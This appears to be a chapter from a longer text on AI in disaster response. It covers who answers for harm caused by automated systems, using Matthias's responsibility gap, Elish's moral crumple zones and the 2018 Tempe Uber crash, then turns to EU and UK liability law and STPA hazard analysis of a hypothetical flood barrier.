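Roles change during a disaster. HAC-ER's planner had four kinds of responder in the trials, so it had no role for a plumber who turns up with a boat. The composite miners coped with bad conditions because each man could do several jobs, and a planner with fixed roles loses some of that flexibility unless headquarters can add new roles quickly. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (Leijnse, 2021) proposes that crews agree in advance whom an AI agent should notify when the weather turns dangerous, and whether a robot should then take over a task. Thirteen firefighters and eleven researchers helped to develop or assess the idea, mostly through interviews and ratings. Such agreements should help with changes that firefighters expect,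 such as a change of wind, but they can't cover a role that nobody has thought of.

Volunteers are the hardest group to represent in a trial. Ramchurn and colleagues noticed that winning points mattered much more to non-experts than to professionals, who put casualties first and kept their own records on paper. Students in the campus trials lost only a few points if they ignored an instruction, but a volunteer in a real flood may drown by following one. Real operations after an earthquake also last for days, not half an hour. The exact acceptance rates from the trials are therefore a poor guide to a real rescue. People in a real rescue probably also ignore plans that don't fit what they know, even more than in the trials, because professionals know more and have more to lose. The trial results for sorting information remotely carry over best, because the real job hardly differs from the practice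 version. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, for example, volunteers marked populated areas on satellite images and HAC-ER's mapping software combined their answers.

Some needs are rare in the data that models learn from. In the experiment by Dcruz and colleagues, the model sorted 81% of social media posts correctly. It found 89% of the posts about damaged infrastructure but only 51% of those about affected people, including the injured, the dead and the missing. It had far fewer examples of these posts. All the posts in the dataset came from disasters in 2017. A service that judged this model by its overall accuracy could install it without realising that it misses about half of the posts about affected people.

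Other needs produce no data. A district may send no reports because nothing happened there, or because nobody has a working phone. HAC-ER's second map shows where the software is uncertain, which gives a commander a reason to send a drone or a crew to look. Doing so takes resources away from places where people are known to need help, so commanders under pressure will be tempted to put it off. Setting aside a few drones for districts that send no reports, before reports start arriving from elsewhere, would make that temptation easier to resist.

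## Who answers for harm

Suppose triage software puts a casualty at the bottom of its list because a drone couldn't read her heart rate, and she dies before a crew arrives. An engineer wrote the ranking rule, the rescue service bought the software, and an operator approved the list. Accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Assigning duties beforehand helps settle who has that obligation (see "Assigning duties and authority"), but the engineer, the service and the operator may each still have a fair excuse.

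### Matthias's argument

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave everybody with a fair excuse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is rightly responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
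3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Someone who can't predict what a machine will do in a particular case doesn't have enough control to be responsible for the result.
5. So nobody is rightly responsible for some of the harm that these machines do.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will serve the building well in the long run, but nobody can predict which mistakes it will make as it learns.

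Matthias doesn't think human supervision solves the problem. A program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist can't have an experienced pathologist check its work. He also thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same jobs.

The usual reply denies premise 4 by holding that designers, employers and commanders remain answerable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. Similarly, being unable to predict which trees will burn doesn't excuse someone who lights a bonfire in a dry forest.

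Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He writes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling that type of lift without a proper warning, but that this is a different point, and there might have been no safer type to sell. He also dismisses statistics, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out errors. This seems to be his weakest step, because people often answer for risks they know only as rates. A company that knows its car fails to recognise one pedestrian in 10,000 knows enough to decide whether the car should be on the road.

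So premise 4 is false as stated, at least for anyone who knew or should have known about the risk. The reply is weaker when twenty people each knew a small part of the risk and none knew enough to see the danger.

Some philosophers accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took proper care, and that society tolerates this if the risk is as low as is technically feasible and no one person bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that people mostly agree on what counts as proper care for bridges but disagree about it for AI. If engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly conclude that nobody was to blame in cases where the public would reasonably disagree.

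### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias considered only one kind of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who can fairly take the blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to each other | A doctor can't tell a patient how the software reached her diagnosis |
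| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A welfare office relies on a contractor who won't disclose why its software made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Soldiers know the laws of war but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully |

Closing one gap in responsibility can leave the others open. A company can compensate a victim's family without anyone having to explain what happened. An explanation of a program's output may help the doctor using it, but an explanation that experts piece together months after an accident doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the accident.

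These gaps can also occur when no machine learning is involved. Before the strike on the school in Minab, apparently nobody had the job of checking how old the intelligence was, which is a gap in active responsibility. The Pentagon then did not make its review public, which left a gap in public accountability. Active responsibility matters most for critical functions because it is the only one of the four kinds of responsibility that concerns preventing harm rather than answering for it.

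### The moral crumple zone

A person with limited control over an automated system may also be wrongly blamed when the whole system fails, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error, although the operators' instruments had misled them. Elish finds a similar pattern in the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, as on Air France 447, only the pilot counts as having malfunctioned under the rules.

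Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story became public only after a months-long investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of a problem was patients' reports of pain. She expects operators to become crumple zones, absorbing the blame, mainly where an accident makes news at once and they appear to have been able to prevent it.

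Her cases illustrate the idea but can't show how common it is. Some operators do deserve blame, so whether a case fits depends on how much control the operator really had and whether others with as much control escaped blame.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

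| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver could now see Herzberg |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a crash is imminent and holds back the brakes for a second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

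Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Several of Uber's decisions had left Vasquez as almost the only safeguard. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had sometimes met pedestrians away from crossings, but the software wasn't able to account for them. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber's engineers had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's.

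They had also designed the software not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. If the brakes had acted at once, braking from 44 miles per hour at the software's limit of 0.71 g, starting when it detected the danger, would have cut the impact speed to under 20 miles per hour.

About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, so they were unlikely to notice if an operator wasn't looking at the road.

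The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, as contributing factors. It also called long distraction of this kind a typical effect of automation complacency, for which Uber should have planned. (The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.)

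The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to another county. That county's chief prosecutor cleared the company of criminal liability in a letter (Polk, 2019). Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal).

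In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports both sides' arguments. The prosecutor said Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. The defence said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone. It also said a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car alone.

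The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so her control was not very limited. Elish wrote before the final report, when it still seemed possible that Vasquez had been looking at the car's own screen, as her job sometimes required. The NTSB found that she hadn't been using that screen.

But others had at least as much control as Vasquez, so this part of the idea fits well. Uber's managers knew more than she did about the software's limits and had months to act, while she had a few seconds. Vasquez had the least say in how the job was designed, yet she was the only person criminally convicted. The case doesn't fit Matthias's responsibility gap, because nobody had to predict the software's exact mistake to see that one bored person was a poor safeguard.

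### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply to all four gaps.

- **Tracking:** the whole system, people included, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** for each significant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can and can't do. That person also knows that she may have to answer for what it does, and is capable of living up to that role.

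In Tempe, the system responded to the reasons of Uber, which wanted to develop its software quickly, and of Arizona's government, which wanted to attract technology companies. But it didn't respond well enough to the reason everybody shared, which was to avoid running anyone over. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that Uber and the state also bear some moral blame, and owe Herzberg's family and the public an explanation.

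It is harder to judge whether the tracing condition was met. According to the NTSB, Vasquez had been trained and knew how the system worked. But tracing also requires that she could do what the role demanded, and people are very poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works.

Putting a person at the controls doesn't guarantee meaningful human control, and it isn't always necessary. A dispatcher who has five seconds to veto each of forty assignments doesn't have meaningful control over them. A driverless car might be under meaningful human control with nobody watching if it has its own lane, signs it can read, and few unexpected events to handle.

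The conditions help less when relevant reasons conflict. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo kept its service running so that passengers could reach their destinations, while firefighters needed clear streets. Tracking requires a designer to consider both reasons, but it doesn't determine which should take priority. The city and the company have to decide that, preferably in advance.

### Oversight that works

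In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective human oversight of an AI system. Longo cites these conditions for the supervisors of drone swarms.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the outcome | Kenwood's reviewers cancelled the alert but couldn't stop the police |
| Epistemic access | The relevant knowledge | The controller at Überlingen couldn't see what TCAS had told the pilots |
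| Self-control | The ability to direct her own attention and actions | A dispatcher is too tired to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The will to do the job properly | A reviewer approves everything so that he can go home early |

The same conditions help determine whether it is fair to blame an overseer. If she lacked the power or knowledge to do her job, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job, but if she lacked only the will, she deserves much of the blame herself.

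Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, as many experiments suggest (see "Checking what the machine produces"), so the policies give false comfort. An agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who oversees it, and can blame that person when it fails. The Tempe crash supports his argument, although it involved a company rather than a government, because Uber's engineers relied on Vasquez to brake in emergencies when the software wouldn't.

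The best reply is that Green's criticism holds against rules that an agency can satisfy just by having somebody there, but not against a rule that requires proof that the overseer helps. Without any rule, an agency that wants a faulty system may install it, and nobody would be in a position to prevent it. Overseers sometimes prevent disasters, as the officials did when they called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. A regulator could therefore keep the requirement but make each agency measure how many errors its overseers catch and how many correct outputs they spoil. An agency whose overseers don't help would have to justify the system as if it had no overseers.

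Green's own proposal is close to this. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit both claims to public review. The reply is therefore a good defense of oversight rules only if regulators are willing to reject systems that fail the test. If regulators accept a form stating that somebody is in charge, Green's criticism of the rules holds.

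### Degrees of responsibility

When several people could have prevented harm, it is tempting to measure how responsible each of them was. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to do this in 2004. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's own act made the difference.

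Suppose that stopping an action takes votes from at least two of three reviewers, and none votes to stop it. One reviewer's vote alone would have changed nothing, but it would have been decisive if one colleague had also voted to stop. So k is 1, and each reviewer's degree of responsibility is one half, though a different voting rule could give a different result.

| Votes needed to stop the action | k | Degree of responsibility of each reviewer |
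|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 |

The degrees needn't add up to 1. When two votes are needed to stop an action, they add up to 1.5, so a court couldn't use them to divide the damages. If one of the three had voted to stop, her degree would be 0 and each of her colleagues' would rise to 1, because either could then have stopped the action by switching votes. An organisation that wants every reviewer to feel fully responsible could let any one of them stop an action, but it would get more needless stops.

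The measure covers causation but leaves out most of what people care about when they assign blame. If an attentive driver would have avoided the Tempe crash, Vasquez's degree is 1. Volvo's simulations suggest that its emergency braking could have prevented the crash, and if so, Uber's degree is also 1. Herzberg's is 1 too, since she would have lived if she had used a crossing. The formula gives the same result for a neglected duty, a company's design decision and a pedestrian's mistake. It also leaves out what each of them knew and how hard it would have been to act differently.

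The answer also depends on what the analyst includes. If she treats the disconnected brakes as part of the background, her calculation leaves out Uber's responsibility for them.

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages her degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and none knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of one tenth. The degree of blame is closer to ordinary moral judgement, though it still doesn't account for anyone's duties.

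### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets out who must do what before harm happens. Its strictest rules for systems in everyday use apply to those it classes as "high-risk". These include software that assesses emergency calls, decides which calls get an ambulance, fire engine or police car first, or triages emergency patients. They also include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Flood-warning programs aren't listed as such. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

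Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Under Article 26, a deployer such as an ambulance service must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system becomes dangerous, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the provider.

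Together the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for, especially power and knowledge. They don't expressly require an ambulance service to measure whether its overseers catch errors, so Green's criticism still partly applies. Article 86 slightly narrows the gap in public accountability. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone's health, safety or rights, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. This right doesn't cover the infrastructure systems.

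These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for dispatch, triage and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that already have their own safety rules. Systems that public authorities are already using when the duties begin have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly first.

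A separate directive on product liability covers compensation for harm caused by products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

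The directive largely rejects Matthias's conclusion where compensation is concerned. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. The manufacturer also cannot pay a victim less because somebody else's mistake contributed. If a defective car and an inattentive operator together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer still owes her full compensation, though it may try to recover some of it from the operator.

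The EU's Product Liability Directive leaves some gaps. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The directive also doesn't cover a hospital or ambulance service that used a sound product badly. Those claims fall under national negligence law, which varies between countries. The European Commission proposed a directive to make them easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

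The United Kingdom has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but for self-driving cars it has gone further in protecting the person at the wheel. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must be responsible for how each type of self-driving car authorised by the government drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat can't be guilty of an offence such as dangerous driving. This immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and she hasn't done so within a set time. A company that hides safety information from the regulator commits a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies as a result. Under an earlier act, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

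The government plans to bring the 2024 act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Even then it wouldn't protect a driver in Vasquez's position, because the immunity covers only cars that have passed the government's test, and she was in one that was still being trialled.

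## Designing and testing the whole system

Liability laws give organisations a reason to prevent harm, but engineers still need a way to find where a new system is likely to fail. Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), lets them look for those places on paper. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or machine gives a dangerous order or fails to give a necessary one, often because of a false belief about the situation.

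The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. The analyst lists losses and hazards, diagrams who controls what, identifies control actions that could be dangerous, and works out what could cause them.

### A flood barrier on paper

A hypothetical barrier across a river mouth protects a low-lying city. A forecasting agent predicts the sea level and orders the gates to close, while a duty engineer supervises it and can cancel its orders. Rotterdam has a real barrier of this kind. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, says on its page *Maeslant Barrier* that the barrier closes automatically when the forecast for Rotterdam exceeds three metres above the national reference level, and that a team is on hand whenever flooding is expected.

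The analyst begins with the losses that the people affected can't accept, which here are deaths, flood damage and a wrecked ship. Hazards are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The invented barrier has three:

- It is open while the sea is above three metres.
- It is shut while the river, which can't drain, floods the city from behind.
- Its gates move while a ship is between them.

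A broken motor is left off the list of hazards because it is a cause, and starting from causes makes it easy to overlook dangers in which nothing is broken. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the gates must not move while a ship is between them".

Next, the analyst draws the controllers, with orders running down the page and feedback running up. A responsibility model (see "Assigning duties and authority") would show who has the duty to close the barrier. This diagram adds the orders and information that the duty requires.

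| Controller | Orders it can give | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Water authority | Rules, staffing, budgets | Monthly reports |
| Duty engineer | Close, open, cancel the agent's order | The agent's forecast, alarms, an "order sent" light |
| Forecasting agent | Close, open | Sea and river gauges, weather data |
| Port control | Tells ships to stop or leave | Radar, phone calls from the engineer |

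Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. Here, the agent can shut the gates but has no information about ships. The engineer's light shows that an order went out, but not whether the gates moved. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same defect.

An order can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst goes through all of them for every order in the diagram.

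| How it is unsafe | The agent's order to close | The engineer's order to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The sea is about to pass three metres | A ship is stuck between the gates |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong situation | A ship is between the gates | The surge is real |
| It comes at the wrong time | The gates can't shut before the sea arrives | The gates have already hit the ship |
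| It lasts too long or not long enough | The river is flooding the city from behind | The forecast has got worse since she cancelled |

The *STPA Handbook* calls these four categories provably complete, but this means only that every unsafe order belongs to one of them. The analyst still has to think of the specific cases, such as the ship.

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each entry. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, obeyed a bad order from above or had a false picture of the situation. A correct order may also fail to reach the gates. Six requirements follow from circumstances of this kind:

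1. **The sea gauge loses its connection, and the agent keeps using the last reading.** The agent must treat a reading as missing, and alert the engineer, if it is more than ten minutes old or at the top of the gauge's range.
2. **The agent waits for approval while the engineer is on the phone.** It must alert her six hours before the sea is due to pass three metres, and start the closure half an hour later unless she cancels.
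3. **The engineer cancels a closure, and the storm then turns towards the city.** Her cancellation must lapse after half an hour unless she renews it with the latest forecast in front of her.
4. **The motors lose power after the order goes out.** Her screen must show the measured position of the gates, and a crew must be able to start them by hand.
5. **Nobody tells port control about the closure.** The order must reach port control automatically, and the gates must wait until port control confirms that the opening is clear.
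6. **The agent stops working altogether.** A float switch on the barrier must then take over and start the closure when the sea reaches 1.5 metres.

The six hours allow half an hour for the engineer to object, one hour to clear the ships, an hour and a half to start the gates by hand, two hours for them to shut, and one hour for error in the forecast's timing. Each renewed cancellation uses up some of this time, so her screen should also show how much is left. The float switch starts at 1.5 metres because clearing the ships and shutting the gates take three hours, and the sea could rise half a metre an hour during that time.

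The requirements can conflict. If port control doesn't answer, the gates will stay open while the sea rises. STPA reveals this conflict, but the water authority has to decide before the storm whether to shut the gates when a ship might be in the way.

The same procedure could have saved the hypothetical town whose gauge stopped at four metres. The table would have included the entry "The agent withdraws the alert while the river is rising", and the analyst would have had to ask what could lead the agent to conclude that the river had stopped rising.

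### Does STPA find more hazards?

Two older methods focus mainly on failures. In fault tree analysis, analysts start from an accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each part and work out what would happen if it failed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply all three methods to a train door, anti-lock brakes and the collision-avoidance system TCAS. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but took longer. They found the methods about equally easy to use. The result is encouraging, but the experiment counted requirements without testing whether they prevent accidents, and some of the extra ones might not.

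STPA also considers worst cases without estimating how likely each one is, so it gives a water authority little help in choosing which of the six requirements to pay for first. Researchers have only recently begun to apply the method to the most advanced AI models, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that no hazard analysis method can guarantee finding every hazard.

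### Drills that stretch the system

People may not have time to follow even a good set of requirements. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe three ways organisations fail under strain, with examples from firefighting and crisis management. Organisations need a different kind of drill for each of the three.

**Falling behind events.** Suppose the engineer needs ten minutes to deal with each problem. If a problem arrives every 12 minutes, she can cope all night. If one arrives every eight minutes, she is only one or two problems behind after an hour, but nine behind after six hours, which is an hour and a half of work. A drill with a single fault can't produce this backlog, so the organisers have to keep adding problems until the team can no longer cope, and record how long before that point somebody called for help.

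Automation can hide the early stages of a failure. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automated system compensated for another's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that made it harder for the crew to recover. The drill should therefore let the agent compensate for the first few faults without alerting anyone, as it would in a real storm.

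Teams can work against each other even when each does its own job properly. For example, port control keeps the channel open for ships seeking shelter, while a dam operator upstream releases water to protect the dam, and the river rises behind the shut barrier. To reproduce this conflict, a drill has to include both the port and the dam, with their usual staff, screens and targets. The conflict probably won't appear if one person plays all the outside parts from a script.

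**Persisting with outdated behaviour.** For ten winters, closing early and staying shut has been the right response. This time, heavy rain falls inland and the river becomes the greater danger. The drill should start like a familiar storm, let the usual response succeed for a while, and then change the situation without announcing it. Observers can measure the time from the first sign of the new danger to the first change of plan.

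The San Francisco blackout arguably involved all three patterns. Waymo's helpers fell behind, the company kept driving passengers while firefighters needed clear streets, and its cars still sent confirmation requests that had made sense for a small fleet. But fitting a past failure into these patterns is much easier than predicting the next one, so they are mainly useful for designing drills.

Surge barriers especially need drills because real practice is so rare. In *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, van den Brink and de Goederen estimated that the barrier would close once in ten years on average. They also worried that a closure might damage the barrier and that another storm could arrive before engineers had repaired it. That scenario would make a good drill. Woods also wants tests to cover the period after a disruption, when people and machines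 have to resume work while its effects linger.

### Measuring how people cope with a failing AI

Drills are easier to compare if they produce a score. Liu has proposed a stress test for people who work with AI. The experimenter chooses a task, measures how well people do it, makes the AI's advice worse by a known amount, and keeps measuring. Let q₀ be the score before the change and q(t) the score at time t afterwards. The loss at time t is

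1 − q(t)/q₀,

or zero if the score is above q₀. Liu reports the deepest loss, the average loss over the whole period, and how long people take to return to, say, 90% of their earlier score.

In one existing dataset, people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. After 20 of the 30 trials, the accuracy of one group's AI dropped from 80% to 20%. That group's share of good final choices fell from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five trials, then recovered to 32.8% over the last five. Relative to its earlier level, the share was down 70% at its lowest and about 62% on average across those ten trials. Only four of the 48 players whom Liu could score individually got back to 90% of their earlier level.

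The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, hardly changed, so harder positions don't explain the fall in their score. But the earlier score includes the benefit of good advice, and some of the fall comes from losing that benefit. Comparing the players' final choices with their unaided ones would show how much worse they did with bad advice than with none.

Liu studies AI that is only occasionally wrong, comparing people's answers before and after they see wrong advice. Accuracy fell from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% among healthcare professionals judging skin conditions. In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. People who ignore the AI would therefore score well on a test that measured only resistance to bad advice.

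For a team, q(t) becomes the quality of the team's work while one AI failure affects all its members. The test can show whether the team's separate checks, calls for help and overrides keep the service going. Liu warns against averaging individual scores, because three people who each cope badly might still correct one another.

Suppose two barrier control rooms each make the right decision in 90% of simulated storms. The agent's forecasts then get worse, and each room faces four more rounds of storms.

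| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Deepest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 45% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 15% |
| Room B | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 30% | 30% |

Room A has the better average, but a real barrier may face only one storm before anybody notices that the forecasts have got worse, so Room B is safer for the city. Room A would be better for a service that handles hundreds of small, reversible decisions a day.

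Liu tested the scoring method on data from five existing studies with a total of 1,074 people, but had looked at those data while developing it. Each person worked alone with an AI. The team version is only a proposal, and future experiments still need to compare new interfaces under the same planned failure.

### Choosing safeguards

Safeguards protect against different failures, so a water authority can't choose between them without knowing which failure it fears most.

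| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | At the barrier | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare human capacity | People fall behind | A second engineer on stormy nights | Queueing arithmetic, and studies in which very busy people did worse |
| A limit on how many machines run | Many machines need help at once | One engineer supervises no more than two barriers | Queueing arithmetic and the San Francisco blackout |
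| A fallback state that needs no help | Nobody answers | The float switch | Stopping-distance arithmetic, though stopped robotaxis have blocked ambulances |
| Manual drills | People lose skills or keep old habits | Crews practise closing by hand | Studies of colonoscopy, which disagree about whether skills fade |
| Diverse checks | Checkers miss the same errors | A forecast from a separate weather service | Experiments in which independent pairs of inspectors found far more targets than individuals |
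| Reports of near misses | Staff know of a danger and managers don't | Engineers log every late closure | Protected reporting in aviation and medicine, for which Kroll and colleagues give no figure for accidents prevented |

Diverse checks have the most direct support, because experimenters counted the errors that got through. The other entries rely on arithmetic, single cases or disputed studies, and no entry includes a count of accidents prevented.

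Some safeguards create risks elsewhere. When a city limits its robotaxis, some crashes that they would have avoided still happen. The barrier has no fallback position that is always safe, because open gates let in the sea and shut gates hold back the river. The float switch must therefore be paired with a device that opens the gates when the river is higher than the sea.

The water authority should probably pay first for the separate forecast and the float switch. A second engineer is valuable when there is too much work, but she can't do much about a false forecast if she has the same screen as her colleague. (See "Supervising many machines from a distance" for workload and "Errors that people and machines share" for checkers.)

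### Do organisations cause disasters?

The water authority might meet all six requirements and then cut the hand crew to save money after three quiet winters. Kroll and colleagues argue that decisions like this cause disasters more than faulty components do. In their account, somebody usually knew about the danger beforehand, but money, haste or fear of bringing bad news kept the organisation from acting, and better components don't remove those pressures.

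An internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The bank responded by changing its risk model's assumptions, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. At Chernobyl, a safety test started many hours late because nearby factories needed the power to meet their quotas. The night shift therefore had to run the test, and didn't recognise how dangerous the reactor's condition had become.

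Their remedies include letting staff report dangers without fear of punishment, and having teams imagine that their project has already failed and explain why. They warn that a manager can't simply impose a safety culture. In experiments, for example, people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when their colleagues knew that the dissent wasn't sincere.

The "error budget" that engineers use at large internet companies may be a better model for the barrier. Managers agree beforehand how much a service may fail, and if it exceeds that amount, new features have to wait. Managers can still overrule this, but the company deliberately makes it difficult. The water authority could agree before winter that after two late closures, it won't cut staff until it has fixed the cause.

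The case histories can't establish how much organisations matter compared with components. Kroll and colleagues chose disasters to study and then looked for haste and suppressed warnings, which are also common in organisations that never have a disaster. Chernobyl's reactor was also a type that became unstable at low power, and a tired night shift at a more stable reactor would probably have caused far less harm.

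Engineers can therefore reply that better machines, including better AI models, remove many hazards at source. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and software that recognises a stopped school bus doesn't need to ask a hurried helper about it. CGI, which built the Maeslant Barrier's control software, says that the Dutch ministry thought it safer to let a computer decide when to close. CGI's reason is that people get one decision in 1,000 wrong, but that figure is suspiciously round and CGI has a commercial interest in selling software. Kroll and colleagues partly agree with the engineers, since they also prefer eliminating a hazard through redesign to merely controlling it.

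The strength of this reply depends on what causes the remaining failures. Suppose that the barrier fails to close in 15 of every 1,000 dangerous storms, ten times because of bad forecasts and five because of lost power, failed gauges or cancellations that nobody lifted. A model with a tenth of the forecasting errors reduces the total from 15 to six, but another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 5.1. Improving the model is therefore the best investment at first but hardly helps later. It may also persuade managers that they no longer need the hand crew, which protects against some of the other five failures.

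It is very hard to prove that whole-system methods prevent accidents. To be 95% confident that a barrier fails in fewer than 1% of closures, an engineer would need to see about 300 closures in a row without a failure, which would take 3,000 years at one closure every ten years. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of accidents doesn't prove that a system is safe, and that there is little research on whether popular practices, such as documenting AI systems, make anyone safer. By contrast, a company needs only an afternoon to measure whether a new model is better, which may be one reason companies prefer to spend money on models.

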